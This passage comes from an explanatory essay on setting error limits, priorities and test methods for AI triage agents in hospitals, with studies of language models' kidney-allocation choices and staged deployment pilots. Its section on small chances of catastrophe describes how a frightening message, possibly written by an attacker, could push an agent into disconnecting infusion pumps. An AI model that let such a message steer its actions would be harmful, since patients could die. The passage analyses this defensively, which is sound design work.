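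Hupert and colleagues answered that their model does produce a positive but nonlinear relationship between overtriage and deaths when the number of people with minor injuries grows. The two sides therefore agree that overtriage can kill once it uses up capacity that critical patients need. Frykberg's ten data points don't show how many deaths a given overtriage rate causes, so an agent's designer shouldn't use his line to predict a mortality rate. The load-dependent threshold reflects what the two sides agree on, because a needless response does more harm when other alarms are waiting.

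### Why one pair of limits can't fit every agent

Tiyawat and colleagues note that mass-casualty events have no agreed triage targets, and suggest that hospitals might tolerate more undertriage and less overtriage during these events to save scarce resources. Limits on acceptable errors can also differ for reasons other than load.

Which error limits an agent can meet also depends on the base rate of real dangers. Suppose an agent must catch 95% of real dangers, and no more than 35% of its responses may be needless. If one case in ten is real, it can respond to at most 5.7% of the harmless cases. If one in a thousand is real, it can respond to only 0.05% of them. These limits are demanding at the first base rate and probably unachievable at the second.

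The agent can also act on less likely alarms when it can undo its action. Cutting a computer off from the network for two minutes does much less harm than wiping it. If a reversible version of an action reduces c from 1 unit to 0.2 while L stays at 19, the threshold falls from 5% to about 1%. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar point about emergency departments, where high overtriage is more common because quick scans let staff downgrade a patient soon afterwards.

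Reviewing dismissals, by contrast, raises the threshold for acting. If a second reviewer catches 80% of wrongly dismissed alarms in time to prevent the harm, acting at once saves only 3.8 units instead of 19, so the threshold rises to 21%. The lower threshold applies if nobody will look at a dismissed alarm again, which is why AIDA's stricter standard for dismissal made sense.

The same average error rate is more dangerous if several agents make their mistakes together. Suppose that 20 wards each face a real danger on the same night, each ward's agent has a 5% chance of missing it, and the hospital's emergency team can rescue up to three wards. The expected number of misses is one. If the agents err independently, there is a 1.6% chance of more than three misses. If every ward runs the same model and the agents always succeed or fail together, there is a 5% chance that all 20 wards will need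 rescuing at once.

Mistakes can also cluster in one group of people. Of the 254 undertriaged patients in Norway, 38 died. Of those 38, 36 were over 64 and 37 had been hurt in low-energy falls, such as a fall at home. A hospital could lower its overall undertriage rate by improving care for young crash victims without making older people who fall any safer. An agent's designer should therefore set error limits for each important group and kind of danger, as well as an overall limit.

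### Whom to favour

Error limits don't determine whose harm matters most. Suppose an agent controls an hour of a surgical team's time. One patient needs the whole hour and will certainly die without it. Six others need ten minutes each, and each has a 50% chance of dying without treatment. Treating the six saves three lives on average.

A policy of saving the most lives favours the six. The best argument for it is that everyone would have reason to accept it in advance. If the seven people had to choose a policy before knowing which patient each would be, treating the six would give each person an 86% chance of survival, while treating the single patient would give each only 57%. The objection is that, in practice, people don't have an equal chance of being each patient. Those whose treatment takes a long time will repeatedly be passed over, and they may be people who are already badly served.

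Putting the worst off first favours the single patient, who faces certain death. On this view, the agent should compare what each person stands to lose instead of adding up losses across people. The argument is most convincing when the other losses are small, because it seems wrong to let someone die to spare a thousand people a short delay. It is weaker here, where the others may die as well. If the agent followed it strictly, the team would also spend the hour on a dying patient whom treatment could hardly help, which SALT's grey category is meant to prevent.

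A lottery gives the single patient and the group of six an equal chance. Its best defence is that each person has the same claim to be saved, and a fair draw respects that claim without anyone judging whose life is worth more. It also protects patients from hidden prejudice and from false precision in the agent's estimates. However, a coin toss would save only two lives on average instead of three. A lottery is much easier to defend when two patients have nearly equal needs and prospects, because a random choice then does almost as much good as the best one.

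The cµ rule adds up expected harm, so a designer who uses it with equal weights favours saving the most lives. The designer can still give extra weight to the worst off. If saving someone from certain death counted more than three times as much as saving one of the other patients, the single patient would go first.

### How language models choose

If nobody states these priorities, an agent built on a language model will apply whatever priorities it picked up in training. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models from 2024 and 2025 with people who had decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. When the patients differed only in age or drinking habits, the models mostly agreed with the human majority and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They disagreed more about patients with dependent relatives, and Claude 3.5 Haiku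 preferred patients with fewer dependents.

The differences grew when the models had to weigh one consideration against another. People usually gave age more weight than drinking, but might choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. In cases designed to be controversial, the models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add, and people gave more weight to time on the waiting list.

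The models also answered far more consistently than people did. About 17% of human choices went against the majority, while each model departed from its own usual answer in 0.2% to 6% of its choices. The models rarely chose a coin toss when the researchers offered one. If thousands of hospitals used one such model, they would all favour the same kind of patient, whereas human decision-makers' choices would vary more.

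Training on 3,960 human decisions made the models better at predicting people's choices, by up to about 20 percentage points. They also learned to toss coins, but more than 60% of their tosses were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had preferred a toss.

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) found nearly the opposite behaviour in newer models. The models could give a kidney to one of two patients or decide at random. One patient had no history of unhealthy behaviour, while the other had drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs but had since stopped.

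| Who chose | Gave it to the patient without the unhealthy habit |
|---|---|
| People | 67.6% |
| Models without extended reasoning | 24.7% |
| Models with extended reasoning | 9.4% |

Most models chose at random almost every time. In a related test, they considered patients like the second one about as responsible for their behaviour as people did (4.43 out of 5, compared with a human average of 4.42). But they considered it more unfair than people did to allocate the kidney on that basis (5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9). In their written reasoning, models that chose at random usually acknowledged the patient's responsibility and then set it aside for the sake of equal treatment.

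The two results are consistent if the models rank patients by expected benefit but not by blame. Hosseini and colleagues described otherwise identical patients and told the models to treat the medical effects of the behaviour as equal, so the patients differed only in blame. A few models chose differently for hip replacements, where smoking makes recovery harder. Without extended reasoning, Claude Haiku favoured the non-smoker in 85% of those trials, although it had always chosen at random for kidneys and lung cancer treatment.

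Neither the human answers nor the models' answers settle what is fair. Many ethicists would side with the models in refusing to punish patients for past behaviour, and most of the people surveyed came from Western countries. The practical danger is that a hospital may not know its agent's priorities. A doctor who hears the agent agree that a patient is responsible for an illness could easily expect it to rank that patient lower. The hospital should write down its own priorities and check that the agent follows them, including when patients differ in ways that should not matter.

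### Small chances of catastrophe

If the possible harm is large enough, the action threshold can become tiny. Suppose an agent receives a message warning that malicious software will make every infusion pump in the hospital deliver a fatal dose tonight. Disconnecting the pumps would cause 100 units of harm through missed treatment. If the warning is true, it would also prevent 300 deaths, each counted as 10,000 units of harm, for a total of 3 million units. The agent should therefore disconnect the pumps if the warning has more than about a 1 in 30,000 chance of being true.

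There is a good case for taking unlikely dangers seriously. Hospitals keep backup generators even though a power cut on any given day is very unlikely, and few people would call that irrational. An agent that ignored every danger with a probability below 1% would save time almost every day, but it would fail to act when a serious one occurred.

The objection is that anyone who can write a frightening message could then control the agent. If the sender changes the message to threaten 30,000 patients across the region, the threshold falls to about 1 in 3 million, although the sender has provided no new evidence. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed robber who promises the victim an enormous reward for handing over a wallet, and who can always promise more if the victim is doubtful.

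One reply is that claims of greater harm should be harder to believe. A message is evidence of danger only if people are more likely to send it when the danger is real. If hoaxers can threaten 30,000 patients as easily as 300, and real attacks on the larger scale are a hundred times rarer, the bigger threat has no more expected harm than the smaller one. This reasoning works for many hoaxes, but the probability may not always fall as fast as the claimed harm rises. The agent also can't measure very small probabilities well, because it would need tens of thousands of similar cases to test an estimate of 1 in 30,000.

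If a designer instead tells the agent to ignore any danger below some fixed probability, the ignored risks can add up. If an agent ignores a thousand independent dangers that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one of them will happen. A cap on the harm that the agent may consider, if low enough to stop the hoaxer, may also make the agent neglect a real disaster.

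The agent should also consider catastrophes that its own response could cause. Disconnecting every pump might kill patients who depend on them, and an attacker may have written the warning for that purpose. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance that disconnecting the pumps would kill ten patients adds another 100 units to the expected harm of disconnecting them and doubles the threshold.

Often the best response is a quick check that could expose a hoax, such as inspecting one pump or calling the manufacturer. But if the possible loss is 3 million times the effort of a check, almost any story would be worth checking, and enough stories would fill the agent's day. A designer can prevent this by reserving a fixed share of the agent's time, perhaps 5%, for improbable catastrophes and ranking them within that share by the quality of the evidence. The agent would then spend more time on a warning only if independent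 evidence, such as a pump reading, made it more likely to be true. The reserve might be too small on a day with two real catastrophes, but it would prevent a message from taking up the agent's day merely by describing a worse disaster.

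## Testing a triage policy before deployment

A designer who has set limits on errors still has to test whether the agent stays within them. Written cases, replayed records, simulations and staged exercises can help. A hospital can also run a silent trial, in which the agent makes decisions about live cases but nobody acts on its decisions. It can then release the agent in stages, giving it authority over only a few cases at first.

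| Method | Does the agent find its own evidence? | Do alarms compete? | Do its actions change what follows? | Do testers know the true answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written cases | No | Rarely | No | Experts supply one, but may disagree |
| Replayed records | Sometimes | They could, but rarely do | No | Usually, if someone has labelled the events |
| Simulation | If the simulator includes searches | They can | Yes | Yes, in an invented world |
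| Staged exercise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the dangers the organisers planted |
| Silent trial | Yes, but only by reading data | Yes | No | Only for cases that someone followed up |
| Staged release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for cases that someone followed up |

Written cases are inexpensive and easy to repeat, but their answers are less certain than they look. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues had 60 vignettes rewritten in patients' own words, a physician found that eight of the rewrites had changed the urgency or the content. Another physician reviewed 15 disputed chatbot answers and chose a level of care within the original study's accepted range for only six.

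A replay usually gives firmer answers about which alarms were real, but the recorded events can't respond to the agent. In a simulation, the agent's actions have consequences, though only within the programmed world. A staged exercise comes closest to real triage, but it is expensive, so samples are small, and the organisers can plant only the dangers they have thought of. Live tests include surprises, but nobody may ever learn whether a dismissed alarm was real.

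### Measuring a whole policy

Most published tests of language models present one alarm or patient at a time, as the chatbot vignettes and ALERT-BENCH do. These tests measure classification, which is only part of triage. Suppose the suspicious login (B) and the cooling fault (C) at the hospital are real, the server alarm (A) is false, and two agents both decide that all three alarms need handling. A classification test gives the two agents the same score. But the agent that works in the order C, B, A allows 74 units of harm, while the one that works in the order A, B, C allows 184.

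Arslan's simulated disaster, the staged network attacks and the power-grid competition are exceptions because several problems competed for limited resources. A designer can also turn an existing benchmark into a triage test by delivering several cases together, setting a handling time for each and running a clock while the agent thinks. ALERT-BENCH would suit this because Tsegai and colleagues kept the original time of every event.

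The main score for such a test could be harm-weighted delay:

H = Σ hᵢ × dᵢ

The sum covers only real dangers. Here hᵢ is the harm danger i does per minute, and dᵢ is the number of minutes from its alarm until somebody deals with it. If the agent dismisses a real danger, dᵢ keeps increasing until someone else finds the danger or it can do no more harm.

A single night's score depends heavily on luck. The order C, B, A is better on average, but if the server alarm had also been real, it would have allowed 924 units of harm and A, B, C only 684. Testers should therefore run every policy on the same large set of nights, so that luck affects them all equally. They should also test simple rules, such as first come, first served and the cµ rule, because complicated agents sometimes do worse than simple ones.

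Testers should count misses separately for each level of severity, because a low overall miss rate can include a few disastrous misses. They should also measure how many minutes of work the agent passes to people, including at the busiest times. An agent that escalates 48 alarms a day averages two an hour, but if 30 of them arrive within ten minutes, one person will struggle to cope.

Testers also need to know how the policy behaves as alarms multiply. They can keep the real dangers the same, add more and more harmless alarms, and record how H changes. Performance can deteriorate suddenly. If alarms arrive at random, each takes exactly five minutes and the agent handles them in order of arrival, the average wait is 2.5 minutes at six alarms an hour, 7.5 minutes at nine and 27.5 minutes at eleven. At twelve, the queue grows without limit. A test at six alarms an hour would give little warning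 of this. Tsegai and colleagues chose the recording with the fewest alerts of the eight available, which made repeated runs practical, but that recording was also the least like an alarm flood.

### How many real dangers a test needs

Suppose that a test contains n real dangers and the agent catches all of them. If the agent's true miss rate is m, the chance of this perfect result is

(1 − m)ⁿ

If a policy misses 5% of dangers, the chance that it catches all of 59 independent dangers is just under 5%. A test with 59 independent dangers and no misses therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 dangers with no misses, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. After a test of n dangers with no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3 ÷ n.

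Good agents also often fail a small test. An agent with a true miss rate of 1% would miss at least one of 59 dangers, and so fail, 45% of the time. A test with 181 dangers that allows up to four misses provides the same assurance, and that agent would pass it 96% of the time. The designer has to fix the size and the pass mark beforehand, because adding cases until the result looks good makes the test too easy to pass.

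AIDA missed 7 of 225 attack alerts, a miss rate of 3.1% with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 6.3%. Even if the alerts were independent, this result would not quite show that the true miss rate is below 5%.

But 220 of these alerts came from web scans. An agent that recognises one alert from a scan will probably recognise the next, so the second adds little information. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by the design effect,

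1 + (g − 1) × r

where g is the number of cases in each group and r measures how closely results within a group agree, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. If the alerts came in groups of 15 and r were 0.2, the design effect would be 3.8. The 225 alerts would then be worth only about 59 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between about 0.8% and 11%.

The most serious attacks may have very few test cases. Only two of the 225 alerts came from an attacker gaining administrator rights, so an agent that caught both could still have a true miss rate of up to 78% for such attacks. Even if the four emergency vignettes in the ChatGPT Health study were independent, a system that passed all four could still have a miss rate of up to 53%.

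### Sampling rare dangers deliberately

If one alarm in a thousand is real, a tester would need about 59,000 alarms from normal operation to collect 59 real dangers. A quicker method is to include a higher proportion of real dangers in the test, then correct the results for the difference. Albalawi and colleagues took the first step when they tested GPT-5.2 on 1,000 simulated patients, 200 from each of the five ESI urgency levels. Real emergency departments see a very different mix. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) recorded only 1,245 patients at the most urgent level among 198,494 hospital visits, or 0.6%.

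To correct the results, the tester weights each case by dividing its type's share of cases in service by that type's share of the test. Suppose a test has 200 real dangers and 200 harmless cases, and the agent escalates 190 of the dangers and 20 of the harmless cases. About 90% of its escalations in the test are right. If one alarm in a hundred is real in service, each danger gets a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 and each harmless case gets 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98. The weighted total is 3.8 for right escalations and 39.6 for wrong ones, so only about 9% of escalations in service would be right.

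Importance sampling applies the same idea to simulations. Suppose that a cooling failure and a cyberattack happen together on one night in 10,000. A simulation of 1,000 ordinary nights would have only a 9.5% chance of including such a night. The tester can instead make the two happen together on one night in ten and give each of these nights a weight of 0.001. If the agent fails on 20 of these 100 nights, the estimated rate of such failures in service is one night in 50,000. The method depends on knowing the true frequency. If the two emergencies really happen together on one night in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low.

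Importance sampling requires the tester to know which situations are dangerous, whereas adaptive stress testing, first developed for an aircraft collision avoidance system, searches for them. A second program controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as when alarms arrive and which sensors fail. It receives a reward when the agent fails, and a larger one if the disturbances were likely, which steers the search towards plausible failures. For a triage agent, the search might reveal that a minor alarm arriving every four minutes makes the agent keep restarting its plan. Because the search tries to cause failures, the share of runs that fail doesn't show how often the agent would fail in use. Testers can use the search to find faults, then use a weighted sample to measure how often those faults matter.

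### Learning from past decisions

A hospital may have years of records showing which alarms staff answered and what they found. Off-policy evaluation uses records like these, from decisions made under an old policy, to estimate the results of a new one. *AI as an intervention* recommends off-policy evaluation and silent trials to prepare for an expensive controlled trial.

The simplest method gives each recorded decision the weight

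chance that the new policy would choose this action ÷ chance that the old policy chose it

and then averages the weighted harm. If staff answered a random fifth of the low-priority alarms and the new policy would answer all of them, each answered alarm counts five times and the ignored ones count zero.

Reweighting past records works only if the old policy sometimes did what the new one would do. If staff never answered a certain kind of alarm, reweighting can't show what answering it would have achieved. The records also have to include the reasons for each choice. If a nurse went to one patient first because the patient looked pale, and the log doesn't mention this, answering that kind of alarm would look more useful than it is.

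Triage is also harder to test because each decision affects the next. If the old and new policies choose the same next alarm half of the time, they agree on ten choices in a row only about once in a thousand sequences, so a direct estimate for a whole shift would use very few records. Evaluating one decision at a time uses more of the data but leaves out how each decision changes the queue.

The most serious gap is that dismissed alarms usually have no recorded outcome. Suppose staff checked 300 of 1,000 alarms and dismissed the other 700. If the new agent would have escalated 100 of those 700, the log can't show how many of the 100 were real dangers and how many were false alarms.

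The hospital can again use a random sample of the dismissed alarms to estimate how many were real dangers. If it checks 70 of the 700, or a tenth, and finds two real dangers, there were probably about 20 among all the dismissed alarms. Staff would then have caught 30 of 50 dangers, or 60%. Because the estimate is based on only two cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 84%.

The missing outcomes can also distort what counts as a real danger. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If everyone missed a patient's sepsis, the patient would be counted as not having it, and a correct warning from the software would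 be counted as a false alarm.

### Silent trials of clinical alerts

This sepsis software shows why hospitals need to test an alarm locally. Epic, which makes electronic health records, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. In 2021, an outside study found that it caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and that only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, which means it had a 63% chance of giving a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

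Results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. The lowest comes from a study that counted only the scores from before treatment began, which reduced the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47. The model used antibiotics as an input, so it may partly have been detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that other Epic prediction tools also performed worse and less consistently in outside studies than in the company's own figures.

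Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital trains on its own records. Dutta and colleagues ran a silent trial of it at nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States from March to August 2024. The model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, but staff never saw the scores. The AUROC was 0.89. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model would have caught 82.4% of sepsis cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. It would have flagged 21.2% of all patients, of whom only 11.4% had sepsis.

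The average includes many easy cases. About 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Hardly any of them had sepsis, and it is easy to give them low scores. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. It was also 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. The results also varied across three standard definitions of sepsis, with between 2,366 and 5,832 patients counted as having it and an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94.

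Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four other health systems. It outperformed the first version at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more false alarms or misses than it expected. At these thresholds, staff would have handled 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

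Those results also leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the software can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, so catching 60% of the remaining patients means catching only about 42% of the total.

In this second study, staff saw the new model's alerts, which may have prompted them to order the cultures and antibiotics that then made a patient count as having sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. The best time for a silent trial is therefore before a hospital first turns on an alarm system's alerts.

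Silent trials can also reveal faults that designers can fix. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicted from kidney scans whether infants had a blocked kidney. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than chance. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent-trial data.

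*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials from 2015 to 2025 but no formal guidelines for running them. Most reported technical scores such as AUROC, while far fewer checked the model's output against the patient's actual condition.

Even a good result doesn't show that patients will benefit, because nobody acts on the alerts during the test. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests Epic's sepsis model improves outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the alerts began. But the hospital may also have started to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone.

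A silent trial of a triage agent should record the full order in which the agent would have handled the alarms. But the agent's plan soon stops matching events. If the agent would have sent a nurse to bed 4 but the real nurse went to bed 7, then a few minutes later it sees bed 7 settled and bed 4 still waiting, the opposite of what its own choice would have produced. A silent trial can therefore test each next step, but measuring the agent's effect over a whole shift requires a simulation or real use.

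### Releasing an agent in stages

Once an agent acts on real cases, people can supervise it closely at first and loosen their control as evidence builds up. In October 2026, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) that Utah had approved an AI from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample.

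The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter rules. In the first stage, two physicians must independently approve each prescription. To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", cases it must refuse or pass to a person, such as severe acne or pregnancy. In the last stage, physicians check at least 10% of cases each month. A severe adverse event returns every case to human review.

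These numbers are enough to reveal common faults but not rare ones. If none of the first 100 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 600 patients without serious harm, the upper limit is 0.5%, which may be acceptable for acne creams but not for infusion pumps.

Two successive tests can be much stronger than one. In another Utah pilot, Legion Health uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests, then more than 99% on the next 1,000. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 2% would pass the first test 44% of the time, but the second less than 1% of the time.

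The state has also tightened the rules for a third pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews common prescriptions. The AI could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total. It must now complete 250 in each group of medications, so good results with one group don't count toward its autonomy with another. A designer could likewise require a triage agent to qualify separately on each kind of alarm.

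Starting a deployment slowly doesn't settle every dispute about it. Doctronic's AI was still in its first stage after about three months. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents in that time, but also no robust evidence of benefit. In April 2026 the state's medical board nevertheless urged the office to suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*.

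An agent that handles alarms is harder to introduce in stages than one that prescribes, because an acne patient can wait for a physician's approval, but a failing pump server does harm while the agent waits for permission. A hospital could begin by letting the agent suggest an order that staff are free to change, then let it take actions that are quick to reverse. It should also increase the load gradually, because an agent that has worked only on quiet nights has hardly been tested at triage. If the hospital introduces the agent to its wards in random order, it can find out whether patients are better off by comparing wards that have the agent with those still waiting for it.
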